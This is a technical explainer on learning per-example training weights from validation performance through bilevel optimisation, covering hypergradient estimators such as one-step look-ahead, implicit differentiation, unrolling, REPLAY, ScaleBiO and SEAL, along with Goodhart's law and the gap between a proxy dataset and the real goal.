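# Learning training-example weights from validation performance, and the risk of optimising them against a proxy dataset

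## Example weights, validation data and Goodhart's law

Example weighting is a machine learning technique that makes some training examples count more than others. In one version, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the model trained with them does well on a small separate dataset. Developers often have a lot of messy training data but only a little that resembles what they care about, and this method lets them use the small dataset to decide how much each example in the large one should count. But the small dataset is only a proxy for the developers' real goal, and optimising hard for performance on it can make that performance a worse measure of the goal. Economists and computer scientists call this danger Goodhart's law.

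### Loss, gradient descent and the three datasets

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as θ. It takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns an output, such as the guess "dog". A loss function measures the error on one example as a number, low for a good answer and high for a bad one. A language model's loss on a text is high when the model gave low probability to the words that actually came next.

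Training is a search for parameters with low average loss, and the usual method is gradient descent. The gradient of the loss lists, for every parameter, how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter grew a little. The algorithm moves each parameter a small step the other way and repeats, often millions of times:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f_i(\theta_t)$$

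Here $f_i$ is the loss on example $i$, $n$ is the number of examples in the current batch and α is the step size. The update multiplies each example's gradient by the same factor, 1/n. Weighting the examples replaces this factor with a non-negative weight $w_i$ for each example. A weight of zero removes the example, and doubling its weight has the same effect as adding a second copy.

Low loss on the training set is weak evidence that a model will do well on new data, because a large model can memorise its training examples, including the wrong labels. Developers therefore hold back a validation set, which they use to make choices about training, such as when to stop, and a test set, which they use only for the final evaluation. In example weighting, the validation set determines far more than usual, since it may set a separate weight for each of a million training examples. Researchers also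 call it the meta set, the target set or the reward set, and a few call it the test set, which can cause confusion.

### Why equal weights can be wrong

The simplest reason to weight training examples unequally is that some labels are wrong. Cheap labelling leaves some photographs of cats marked "dog", and a model that fits those labels learns the errors.

Rare classes are another reason to weight examples unequally. Most vehicles in a driving dataset are ordinary cars, but a self-driving system also has to recognise ambulances. With equal weights, ambulances contribute so little to the average loss that a model can fail to recognise them and still have a low loss.

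The third case matters most for language models. Developers train on a broad mixture of web pages, books and code but want good performance on a narrower kind of data. *A Challenge in Reweighting Data with Bilevel Optimization* (Ivanova and Ablin, 2023) gives an example with pictures. If the target data contain only dogs, dog pictures in the training set should get large weights, pictures of other animals should get small weights because they may still help, and irrelevant images should get zero weight.

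Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* that the two best-known rules for weighting examples by their training loss contradict each other. The rule for noisy labels favours examples with low loss, since those are more likely to have correct labels, while the rule for class imbalance favours examples with high loss, since those are more likely to come from the rare class. If a dataset has noisy labels and few ambulances, a correctly labelled ambulance and a saloon car mislabelled "ambulance" may well have the same high loss, and no function of the loss alone can then raise the first example's weight and lower the second's. Ren and colleagues concluded that the problem is "inherently ill-defined" without an unbiased sample of the data the model is meant to handle.

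In *Selective classification using a robust meta-learning approach*, Jain, Shanmugam and Shenoy (2024) tested how weights learned using a validation set respond to label noise and to differences between training and validation inputs. They used artificial regression problems in which they could vary each separately. The learned weights fell as label noise rose, and were higher for examples that were unusual in the training data but typical of the validation data. When both were present, the weights moved smoothly between the two patterns. These results can't be attributed to validation loss alone, because the objective also included a term penalising unstable predictions on the validation set, and changing it made the results worse.

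### The two-level problem

The idea behind all this fits in two lines. Let there be N training examples with losses $f_i$, and M validation examples with losses $f^{v}_j$, where M is usually far smaller than N. Then

$$\theta^*(w) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i f_i(\theta)$$

$$w^* = \arg\min_{w \ge 0} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} f^{v}_j\big(\theta^*(w)\big)$$

For any list of weights w, θ*(w) denotes the parameters of a model trained to minimise the weighted training loss. The aim is to find the weights whose trained model has the lowest average loss on the validation set. This is a two-level, or bilevel, problem because the second minimisation contains the first. The weights must not be negative, because training would push up the loss on any example with a negative weight, which Ren and colleagues warn tends to be unstable. Many versions also require the weights to sum to one. This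 does not restrict which trained models the formula above allows, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number does not change θ*(w).

As a toy example, suppose the model is a single number θ, the training examples are 2, 4 and 12, and the loss on an example x is (θ − x)². Training then sets θ to the weighted average of the three examples. If the validation set contains only the number 3, equal weights give θ = 6 and a validation loss of 9. Weights of ½, ½ and 0 give θ = 3 and a validation loss of zero, as do weights of 0.9, 0 and 0.1. The best weights may therefore not be unique, and validation loss can be the same whether the weight is spread across examples or placed almost entirely on one.

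With a real model, each evaluation of θ*(w) requires a complete training run, so practical algorithms approximate it. Recent work on language models keeps this structure but assigns the weights differently. *Less is More* (2026) gives one weight to each domain, such as Wikipedia or GitHub, instead of one to each document, and uses these weights as the proportions of a training mixture. *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss* (2026) replaces the list of weights with a second network that scores examples, which can also score documents outside the training set.

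The obvious alternative is to set the weights by hand. A standard method for rare classes is to weight each example by the inverse of its class's frequency. If one of two classes makes up 1% of the data, each of its examples gets 99 times the weight of an example from the other class. Ren and colleagues used this as one of their comparison methods on a set of 5,000 handwritten fours and nines, mostly nines. When developers know exactly what is wrong with their data, a hand-set rule takes little effort and is easy to justify, but it does badly with defects they didn't anticipate. If some of the "fours" are mislabelled nines, inverse-frequency weighting multiplies the harm from those examples by the same factor as the benefit from the correctly labelled ones.

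Ren and colleagues argue against training on the validation set alone because it is so small that the model would overfit badly. In the two-level problem, the validation data affect θ only through the weights, so θ is limited to models that some weighting of the training data can produce. In the toy case, no weights can bring θ below 2 or above 12, whatever the validation set contains. This limit protects against overfitting, but the protection weakens as the number of free weights grows, and with one weight per example there are far more weights than validation examples. The validation examples can also be used for training. Ren and colleagues assume that they are already in the training set, and suggest adding them if they are not.

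### Importance weighting and the effective number of examples

Statisticians had a principled way to weight data long before anyone learned weights by gradient descent. Importance weighting gives each example the ratio of its probability under the target distribution to its probability under the training distribution:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

Suppose medical texts make up 10% of the training data and 60% of the target, and that the texts within each group are otherwise alike. Medical texts then get weight 0.6/0.1 = 6 and all others get 0.4/0.9, about 0.44. Averaged over the training distribution, the weighted loss equals the ordinary loss on the target, because the training probability cancels. This works only if every kind of text in the target also occurs in the training data, since weighting can't make up for a kind that is absent.

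Nobody can write down either probability for images or text, but the two-level problem requires only a sample from the target. Under idealised conditions, importance weights are one of its solutions.

Unequal weights have a price, which the effective number of examples expresses. Rescale the weights so that they sum to one, call the results $\bar w_i$, and compute

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar w_i^{\,2}}$$

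*On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021) credits the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish, in 1965. If N independent measurements each have variance σ², their weighted average has variance $\sigma^2\sum \bar w_i^2$, while a plain average of n such measurements has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the formula. The result is N when all the weights are equal and 1 when only one is non-zero. With 1,000 training texts in the medical example, the effective number is about 265, so the weighting aims the data at the right target but makes the average as noisy as a plain average over 265 texts. In the toy case, the weights ½, ½ and 0 fit the validation set perfectly, as do the weights 0.9, 0 and 0.1, but the effective number is 2 for the first set and about 1.2 for the second.

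The effective number is a rough rule of thumb. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, found that its derivation for importance weights relies on so many approximations that they doubt it is a reasonable estimate of accuracy. They also object that the formula uses only the weights and ignores the examples, which matters for training data because a thousand equally weighted copies of one sentence have an effective number of 1,000. So although a low value is a clear sign that the weight is concentrated on relatively few examples, a high value doesn't prove that the examples are varied.

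### Goodhart's law

The law is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist then at the Bank of England. *A Select Bibliography of Published Research by the Reserve Bank of Australia* traces the first reference to the law to his paper on British monetary management, which the Reserve Bank of Australia published in 1976 with the papers of a 1975 conference in Sydney. Goodhart was writing about statistical regularities that linked the quantity of money to the rest of the economy, and he claimed that such a regularity tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a later paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, cites a comparison of developed economies that fits his claim. It found that, in each country, the measure of money that the authorities targeted related to the economy differently from the measures they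 did not target.

Most people know the law in another form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) attributes this wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

In economics, Goodhart's law usually works through people changing their behaviour. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, apply this version to machine learning by modelling people who alter their data once they know the formula that will score them. Learned example weights can produce a Goodhart effect without anyone changing their behaviour. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define the effect broadly enough to cover both cases, as optimisation that makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. Only some of the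 kinds they list involve anyone reacting. El-Mhamdi and Hoang go further and count ordinary overfitting as a case of the law, with average loss on a sample as the measure and expected loss on new data as the goal.

### The proxy gap and the sampling gap

Two separate things can come between a low validation loss and a good model. Suppose developers want a model that answers patients' questions well, and their validation set is 500 questions from medical examinations. The 500 may be an unrepresentative draw from all the examination questions there are. And examination questions differ from what patients ask. Write $\hat L_{\text{val}}$ for the measured loss on the 500, $L_{\text{val}}$ for the expected loss over all examination questions, and $L_{\text{goal}}$ for the loss on patients' questions. Then, for any trained model,

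$$L_{\text{goal}} - \hat L_{\text{val}} = \underbrace{(L_{\text{goal}} - L_{\text{val}})}_{\text{proxy gap}} + \underbrace{(L_{\text{val}} - \hat L_{\text{val}})}_{\text{sampling gap}}$$

More validation data shrinks only the sampling gap. For a model fixed in advance, four times as many questions roughly halve the gap's typical size. Choosing weights for their low measured loss makes the gap worse, because it favours weights that happen to suit the sample, so their measured loss tends to be too low. With enough examination questions, the sampling gap still becomes negligible. More questions do not change the proxy gap, because they are still examination questions. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, make the same distinction for machine learning in general, between estimation errors from finite data and misspecification of the goal, and link both to Goodhart's law.

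Developers of language models knowingly accept a proxy gap. *BLISS* (2025), a method for selecting pretraining data, uses validation data in place of data from the eventual task, because task data are generally unavailable during pretraining and the two are often similar. The degree of similarity is hard to check, since a fresh test set from the same source as the validation set reveals the sampling gap but not the proxy gap.

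Even a deliberate copy of a dataset can differ from the original by more than chance would explain. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points across the models they tried. Random sampling of the 10,000 new images could account for about one point either way, and Recht and colleagues attributed most of the drop to a systematic difference between the two distributions.

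Yet the ranking of the models hardly changed, so choosing a classifier by its score on the old images would also have given a good one for the new images. If the gap between the proxy and the goal is the same for every option, the option that minimises the proxy also minimises the goal. The gap becomes harmful when it varies between options. Recht and colleagues compared a modest number of classifiers that people had designed. An algorithm that adjusts a million example weights uses the gradient of the validation loss to search a vastly larger space, and may end at weights for which the gap is much wider than it was at the start.

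## How validation loss is turned into example weights

To search that space, an algorithm must estimate how the validation loss would change if each weight increased slightly. These derivatives, one per weight, form the hypergradient, which some papers call the metagradient. It is hard to compute because an example's weight affects the validation loss only through training. A small change in the weight alters the gradient at every step that uses the example, each altered step changes the starting point of the next, and the loss depends only on the final parameters. The methods below all estimate the hypergradient, and they differ mostly in how much of this chain of changes they include.

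### One-step look-ahead

The method that needs the least compute follows a single training step. Ren and colleagues build it into ordinary training, so the model trains only once, with new example weights computed for every batch. At step t, the algorithm draws a batch of n training examples and either a batch of validation examples or, if it is small enough, the whole validation set.

It begins with a trial step. Each training example gets a provisional weight $\varepsilon_i$, and the algorithm writes the next parameters as a function of these weights:

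$$\hat\theta(\varepsilon) = \theta_t - \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i \nabla f_i(\theta_t)$$

The provisional weights all start at zero, so the trial step leaves the model where it is. Its only purpose is to give the algorithm something to differentiate. By the chain rule, the derivative of the validation loss with respect to one provisional weight is

$$\frac{\partial \hat L_{\text{val}}(\hat\theta(\varepsilon))}{\partial \varepsilon_i}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0} = -\alpha\, \nabla \hat L_{\text{val}}(\theta_t) \cdot \nabla f_i(\theta_t)$$

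The dot denotes the inner product, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two gradients. The inner product is positive when a small step that lowers the loss on example i also lowers the validation loss, and negative when that step raises the validation loss.

The algorithm now moves each provisional weight from zero by a step of size η against this derivative, which makes it ηα times the inner product. Some of the results are negative, so it clips those to zero. It then divides by the total so that the weights in the batch sum to one. Both step sizes cancel in the division, leaving

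$$w_i = \frac{\max\big(\nabla \hat L_{\text{val}} \cdot \nabla f_i,\ 0\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max\big(\nabla \hat L_{\text{val}} \cdot \nabla f_j,\ 0\big)}$$

with all gradients taken at $\theta_t$. So among the examples that survive the clipping, the weight is proportional to the inner product of the training and validation gradients. Last comes the real step, an ordinary gradient update with these weights. If no example in the batch has a positive inner product, all the weights are zero and the batch contributes nothing.

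Each weight lasts for one step. When an example comes up again, the algorithm computes a new weight from the current model. The weight also depends on the other examples in the batch, because the weights in a batch sum to one even when most of its examples are bad.

Gradients can distinguish the mislabelled saloon car from the real ambulance even when their losses are equal, because the two examples push the model in different directions. In a simple layered network, the gradient for one layer's parameters is the product of the layer's input and an error signal passed back from the output. Ren and colleagues show that the inner product of two such gradients is therefore a sum over layers, with each layer contributing the similarity of the inputs times the similarity of the error signals. The mislabelled saloon has similar inputs to the correctly labelled cars in the validation set, but its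 error signal points the opposite way, so those cars lower its weight. The real ambulance resembles the validation ambulances in both its inputs and its error signal.

Neural network software computes a loss in a forward pass and its gradient in a backward pass. One-step look-ahead runs both passes on the training batch and both on the validation batch. It then runs a backward pass through the earlier backward pass to reach the provisional weights, and a final backward pass for the real step. Ren and colleagues estimate that this takes about three times as long as ordinary training, and a smaller validation batch would reduce the time.

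### A model with one number

Suppose again that the model is a single number θ, currently 0, and that the loss on a target x is ½(θ − x)². The gradient is θ − x. The validation set contains one target, 1, so the validation gradient is −1. The training set contains three targets.

| Training target | Gradient at θ = 0 | Inner product with −1 | After clipping | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 0.8 |
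| −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The weighted gradient is 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × (−0.5) = −1.7. With a step size of 0.1, the model moves to 0.17. Equal weights would have moved it only to 0.05, so the look-ahead weights are better for this one step.

The target 2 contributes 1.6 of that 1.7. Its gradient is four times as large as the gradient for the target 0.5, so it also gets four times the weight. Because the weight multiplies the gradient, a large gradient increases an example's contribution both directly and through its weight.

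If the look-ahead weights stay fixed at 0.8, 0 and 0.2 and the model trains until it stops moving, it ends at the weighted average of the targets, 1.7, where the validation loss is 0.245. With equal weights, it ends at 0.5, where the validation loss is 0.125, so the look-ahead weights do worse than no weighting over a full training run.

The two-level problem has a different solution. If the weight on −1 stays at zero, the weighted average of 2 and 0.5 must equal 1, so their weights are 1/3 and 2/3 respectively. The full problem therefore favours 0.5, whereas one-step look-ahead favours 2. At θ = 0, both targets lie in the same direction as the validation target, and 2 produces the larger gradient because it is farther away. One-step look-ahead does not account for the target 2 continuing to move the model upward after it reaches 1.

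### Short-horizon bias

Researchers call this kind of error short-horizon bias. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, studied it for the learning rate (the step size α), which algorithms can also tune by gradient. They analysed a bowl-shaped loss that is steep in some directions and shallow in others, with random gradient noise like that from small batches. A low learning rate reduces the loss almost at once, because it damps the jitter along the steep directions. But it also slows progress along the shallow directions, which matters more in the long run. An algorithm that picks the learning rate for its immediate effect therefore lowers it much too early.

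They found the same bias in neural networks, where tuning with a horizon of 100 steps chose learning rates that were too small by several orders of magnitude. On the artificial problem, the bias disappears and the greedy choice is optimal if the gradients have no noise, or if the loss's curvature and the noise are each the same in every direction.

Wu and colleagues' mechanism can't explain the one-number example, which has no noise and only one direction. The mistake there is judging a weight by its effect on the first training step when the same weight will apply throughout training. In both cases an early gain leads to a later loss, but the evidence from learning rates applies to example weights only by analogy. The one direct link is that shrinking all the weights in a batch together has the same effect as lowering the learning rate, so Ren and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues' result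 as a reason for normalising. Normalising fixes the total weight, but the bias can still affect how that total is divided among the examples.

Recomputing the weights at every step limits the damage. In the example, once θ passes 0.5, the target 0.5 pulls it away from 1 and loses its weight, so the target 2 gets all the weight. If θ then overshoots 1, the validation gradient changes sign and the weight jumps to the targets −1 and 0.5. With a small step size, θ stays close to 1, the correct value, but the weights never settle at 1/3 and 2/3 or at any other values. This does little harm if the developers only want the trained model, but it is a problem if they want to reuse the weights, for instance to select data for a later and larger training run.

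### Implicit differentiation

Another approach skips the path of training and works from its end. When training with weights w has finished, the weighted gradients balance:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j \nabla f_j(\theta^*) = 0$$

Raise $w_i$ by a tiny amount δ. The sum is now off balance by $\delta\,\nabla f_i(\theta^*)$, and the parameters have to shift until it is zero again. How far they shift depends on how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. The Hessian H records this. It is the table of second derivatives of the weighted training loss, with one row and one column for every parameter. The shift that restores the balance is $-\delta\,H^{-1}\nabla f_i(\theta^*)$, and multiplying by the gradient of the validation loss gives the hypergradient:

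$$\frac{\partial \hat L_{\text{val}}(\theta^*(w))}{\partial w_i} = -\,\nabla f_i(\theta^*)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \hat L_{\text{val}}(\theta^*), \qquad H = \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j \nabla^2 f_j(\theta^*)$$

The factor $\nabla f_i$ is the push that example i exerts on each parameter. The inverse Hessian converts this push into a change in the trained model's parameters, which is small in directions where the training loss is steeply curved and large where it is nearly flat. The factor $\nabla \hat L_{\text{val}}$ is the change in validation loss per unit change in the parameters. Ivanova and Ablin interpret the formula as the alignment between the training and validation gradients, measured in a geometry defined by the inverse Hessian. One-step look-ahead measures the same alignment in Euclidean geometry, at the current parameters instead of the trained ones.

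In the one-number example with weights summing to one, H is 1. With equal weights, the model finishes at 0.5, where the validation gradient is −0.5 and the training gradients are −1.5, 1.5 and 0. The hypergradient is −0.75, 0.75 and 0, so the example with target 2 should gain weight and the one with target −1 should lose it. With the look-ahead weights of 0.8, 0 and 0.2, the model finishes at 1.7 and the hypergradient entry for target 2 is +0.21. The positive sign means that this example's weight is now too high, which the look-ahead calculation at θ = 0 could not show.

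Ivanova and Ablin turn the hypergradient into new weights using mirror descent, which multiplies each weight by $\exp(-\eta \times \text{its hypergradient entry})$ and rescales the results to sum to one. With η = 0.5, the equal starting weights in the example become about 0.46, 0.22 and 0.32. The finished model moves from 0.5 to 0.87, and the validation loss falls from 0.125 to about 0.009.

The trouble is the inverse Hessian. A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, and the work of inverting a matrix exactly grows with the cube of its width. Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2019), in *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, replace the inverse with a sum, the Neumann series:

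$$H^{-1} = \alpha \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} (I - \alpha H)^j$$

Here I is the identity matrix, and α must be small enough for the sum to converge. The algorithm repeatedly multiplies H by a vector without ever building H itself. With automatic differentiation, each multiplication takes about as much computation as a gradient. The memory needed does not grow with the number of terms.

In practice, an algorithm must cut the series short. If αH is 0.1 in some direction, ten terms recover about 65% of the true inverse, but in a flatter direction where αH is 0.001, they recover only about 1%. A short series therefore underestimates the inverse most in the directions where the finished model would move furthest. Keeping only the first term replaces the inverse Hessian with a multiple of the identity, which leaves the plain inner product used in one-step look-ahead. Lorraine and colleagues prove that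 keeping i terms is equivalent to differentiating through i steps of gradient descent around the finished parameters.

The formula has stricter requirements than the look-ahead, because training must have finished at a point where the Hessian is invertible. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) point out that estimators of this kind are accurate when the training loss is strongly convex (it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction), but lose their guarantees on large neural networks. The estimators also can't handle settings that don't appear in the training loss, such as the learning rate, but this doesn't rule out example weights, which do appear there.

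Ivanova and Ablin distinguish an exact algorithm, which recomputes θ*(w) after every change of weights, from joint training, which puts the current parameters into the formula instead and updates the model and the weights in turn. Only joint training is practical for large models, but it can reach different, worse weights than the exact algorithm.

### Unrolling

A training run is a long calculation, and a program can differentiate through all of it. This is unrolling. For a run of T gradient steps with fixed example weights, the general formula that Zhou, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization*, give for unrolling becomes

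$$\frac{\partial \hat L_{\text{val}}(\theta_T)}{\partial w_i} = -\alpha \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \nabla f_i(\theta_k)^{\top} \left[\prod_{j=k+1}^{T-1} (I - \alpha H_j)\right] \nabla \hat L_{\text{val}}(\theta_T)$$

where $H_j$ is the Hessian of the weighted training loss at step j. Each term of the sum covers one step of training. It takes the push from example i at step k, carries it forward through the effect of every later step, and compares what is left with the validation gradient at the end. A push in a steep direction soon fades, because later steps correct for it, while a push in a flat direction survives. With T = 1 there are no later steps, and the formula reduces to a single inner product.

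Unrolling enough steps corrects the mistake in the one-number example. With weights of 0.8, 0 and 0.2 and a step size of 0.1, the model reaches 0.97 after eight steps and 1.04 after nine. An algorithm that unrolls eight steps or fewer would still raise the weight on the target 2, but one that unrolls nine or more would lower it because the derivative has the opposite sign.

The obstacle is memory, because automatic differentiation works backwards from the final loss and needs the intermediate results of every step in reverse order. Engstrom and colleagues note that differentiating naively through an entire run would take terabytes of storage even for a small model that recognises handwritten digits. A more careful version saves only the optimiser state after each step and recomputes everything else one step at a time as it works backwards. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages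 for each parameter. At four bytes per number, one saved state of a billion-parameter model, including the parameters themselves, takes 12 gigabytes, so a run of 4,096 steps would still need about 49 terabytes.

The usual compromise is to unroll only a few training steps and accept some short-horizon bias. Even this takes a lot of compute for language models. DataRater unrolls eight steps and needs 64 of Google's TPU chips, according to *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss*.

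### Exact metagradients at scale

Engstrom and colleagues found a way to differentiate through thousands of training steps without saving every state. Their algorithm, REPLAY, fixes everything random about training, such as the order of the data, so that a rerun from a saved state reproduces the same states exactly. REPLAY can then delete a state and rebuild it later.

REPLAY divides the run into k segments and saves only the state at the start of each. To work backwards, it returns to the start of the last segment, reruns it, and divides it into k smaller segments in the same way. It continues until a segment is short enough for all its states to fit in memory, differentiates through those states, deletes them, and moves on to the segment before. For a run of $T$ steps, it holds about $k \log_k T$ states at a time and runs the training steps $1 + \log_k T$ times. With 4,096 steps and k =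 16, it holds 48 states instead of 4,096, but makes four passes through training instead of one. With k = 2, it would hold 24 states and make 13 passes.

REPLAY computes metagradients exactly, up to rounding, but when Engstrom and colleagues applied it to standard training procedures, many of the metagradients were infinite and most did not help to improve anything. This happened because the final loss can be a very jagged function of the training setup. A derivative describes only an infinitesimal change, so on a jagged surface it is a poor guide to the effect of a step large enough to be useful.

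They responded by changing the training procedure. To measure how smooth a procedure is, they train three times, changing the setup by the same small amount each time, and check whether the parameters keep moving in the same direction. Training was smoother with wider networks, with the network's final output scaled down, and with normalisation layers placed before the nonlinear functions. The smoothest procedures lost a little accuracy, but metagradients were far more useful for optimising them.

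Data selection also limits the sense in which the metagradient is exact. The algorithm must decide how many copies of each example to include, but a program can't differentiate with respect to a whole number. The method therefore gives each example a small extra weight at one chosen training step and computes the derivative with respect to that weight. In the main experiment, on images with captions, this was step 2,800 of 3,125, chosen because it made the procedure smoothest. The metagradient therefore measures an example's effect through roughly the last tenth of training, and the method uses this as a substitute for the effect of adding the example to the whole run. After each computation, the algorithm adds or removes one copy of each example in a random part of the data, according to the sign of the derivative, and trains a new model from scratch.

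The method still takes a lot of computing time. A backward pass through a backward pass needs two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass, and it can't yet use the specialised software that speeds up normal training. Engstrom and colleagues applied the method to models of up to two billion parameters.

### Penalty methods

Larger models need an estimator without second derivatives. Penalty methods provide one by training two models and comparing their losses. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ScaleBiO*, start from the requirement that makes the two-level problem hard, that the model must minimise the weighted training loss. They replace it with a penalty for failing to do so. Write $L_{\text{train}}(\theta, w)$ for the weighted training loss. The new problem is

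$$\min_{w,\,\theta_G}\ \max_{\theta_R}\ \ \hat L_{\text{val}}(\theta_G) + \lambda\,\big[L_{\text{train}}(\theta_G, w) - L_{\text{train}}(\theta_R, w)\big]$$

The reference model, with parameters $\theta_R$, trains only on the weighted training data. Its loss has a minus sign, so maximising over $\theta_R$ minimises that loss. The guided model, $\theta_G$, also trains on the validation data. The bracket measures how much worse the guided model fits the training data than the best available model. A large λ penalises this gap heavily and so keeps the guided model close to the reference.

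The derivative with respect to a weight now contains no Hessian:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_i} = \lambda\,\big[f_i(\theta_G) - f_i(\theta_R)\big]$$

The weight of example i rises if adding the validation data to training lowers the loss on that example. An increase in the loss means the example conflicts with the validation data, so its weight falls.

When λ is large, this comparison approximates the result of implicit differentiation. The validation data shift the guided model from the reference by about $-\tfrac{1}{\lambda}H^{-1}\nabla \hat L_{\text{val}}$. The loss on example i therefore changes by about $-\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\nabla f_i^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \hat L_{\text{val}}$, and multiplying by λ gives the implicit formula. Training the second model avoids having to invert the Hessian explicitly. In the one-number example with equal weights and λ = 10, the reference model finishes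 at 0.5 and the guided model at about 0.545. The three estimated derivatives are −0.67, 0.69 and 0.01, against exact values of −0.75, 0.75 and 0. With λ = 100, the first estimate becomes −0.74. Pan and colleagues prove that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/λ when the training loss is smooth and strongly convex.

ScaleBiO trains both models and the weights jointly, updating the reference model, then the guided model, then the weights in each iteration. To save memory, it updates only a randomly chosen block of each model's parameters at a time. This let Pan and colleagues learn weights with a 32-billion-parameter model on eight processors, while a competing method that needs second derivatives ran out of memory on models a quarter of that size. They learn one weight for each data source, with 18 sources in one experiment. The derivative for each weight is the average loss gap over that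 source's examples.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, apply the same idea to single examples. They want to fine-tune a language model on new data without weakening its safety training, so their validation set consists of safe responses. Their objective has a coefficient γ between 0 and 1:

$$\min_{w,\,\theta_G}\ (1-\gamma)\,\hat L_{\text{val}}(\theta_G) + \gamma\,\big[L_{\text{train}}(\theta_G, w) - \min_{\theta_R} L_{\text{train}}(\theta_R, w)\big]$$

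Dividing this by 1 − γ gives Pan and colleagues' objective with λ = γ/(1 − γ). SEAL initialises both models from one that already has safety training. During training, γ can start small and increase, so that the guided model fits the safe responses first and the weighted training data more as γ increases.

Shen and colleagues' experiments use a variant that takes less compute because it drops the reference model. They argue that a very large model could fit every training example almost perfectly, so the reference loss would be close to zero whatever the weights, and subtracting it would change almost nothing. Without the reference model, the higher an example's loss under the guided model, the more its weight falls.

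Dropping the reference loss removes a baseline for difficulty, so a harmless text that is merely hard to predict loses weight in the same way as a text that conflicts with the safe responses. The one-number model is an extreme case, since a single parameter can't fit three different targets. At equal weights with λ = 10, the guided model's losses on the targets 2, −1 and 0.5 are about 1.06, 1.19 and 0.001. Without the reference loss, the rule would move weight away from 2 and towards 0.5, although following the hypergradient would increase the weight on 2. Language models come much closer to satisfying the assumption, but fine-tuning usually stops well before the loss on every text is near zero. *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss* notes that dropping the reference model makes SEAL noticeably less accurate.

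In both methods, the guided model trains directly on the validation data, so it may memorise them. Both methods discard that model and train a separate one on a new training set. ScaleBiO draws this set using the learned weights, while SEAL keeps the highest-ranked examples (the top 80% in its main experiments).

The final model can also be larger than the one used to learn the weights. Shen and colleagues learned the weights in 14 hours with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, then spent 3 hours fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on the top 20% of the examples. Fine-tuning the larger model on all the data took 16 hours.

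### The estimators compared

Zhou and colleagues divide the expected squared error of a hypergradient estimate into squared bias and variance. The approximations above cause the bias, which is the only part the table covers. The variance comes from the particular training and validation examples that the developers happen to have, so exact computation does not remove it. An exact metagradient computed on 500 examination questions still depends on which 500 were used.

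| Estimator | Cost | Memory | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step look-ahead | About three times ordinary training | One model and the record of one step | Ignores all later steps; favours examples with large gradients |
| Implicit differentiation with a Neumann series | One Hessian–vector product per term, at every update of the weights | Does not grow with the length of training | Exact only after training has finished, with an invertible Hessian; a short series undercounts flat directions |
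| Unrolling with every state saved | A training run and a backward pass through it, at every update | One optimiser state per step | None for the steps it covers; short-horizon bias if it covers only a few |
| REPLAY | $1 + \log_k T$ training runs and a backward pass, at every update | About $k \log_k T$ optimiser states | None for the derivative it computes, which may mislead if training is not smooth |
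| ScaleBiO | Two backward passes per update, one for each model | Two models, with updates to one block at a time | Proportional to 1/λ for smooth, strongly convex losses; more while the models are unfinished |
| SEAL without a reference model | One backward pass per update | One model | Lowers the weight of examples that are hard but harmless |

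## One free weight per example, or a function that assigns weights

All these estimators give one derivative per training example, but an algorithm need not adjust every weight separately. It can compute the weights from a smaller set of numbers, ψ, and adjust those instead. The chain rule converts the derivatives:

$$\frac{\partial \hat L_{\text{val}}}{\partial \psi} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\partial \hat L_{\text{val}}}{\partial w_i}\,\frac{\partial w_i}{\partial \psi}$$

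The choice of ψ determines how closely the weights can fit the validation set, and whether they extend to examples that arrive later.

### Free weights and source weights

The most flexible choice is one free weight per example, $w_i = \psi_i$. A million training examples then require a million learned weights, each estimated from the evidence of a single example. Du, Zhao and Li (2026), in *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection*, warn that this can make the estimates noisy and that what the algorithm learns about one example doesn't inform the weights of others. A new example has no weight until the algorithm runs again with that example included.

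At the other extreme, every example from the same source gets the same weight, $w_i = \psi_{s(i)}$, where s(i) is the source of example i, so a mixture of 20 sources needs only 20 weights. *TANDEM* (2026) learns such weights for language models by comparing a reference model with a guided one, much as ScaleBiO does. Before each comparison, it resets the guided model to a copy of the reference model, so the two never become very different. A new document from a known source gets that source's weight, but there is no learned weight for documents from a new source.

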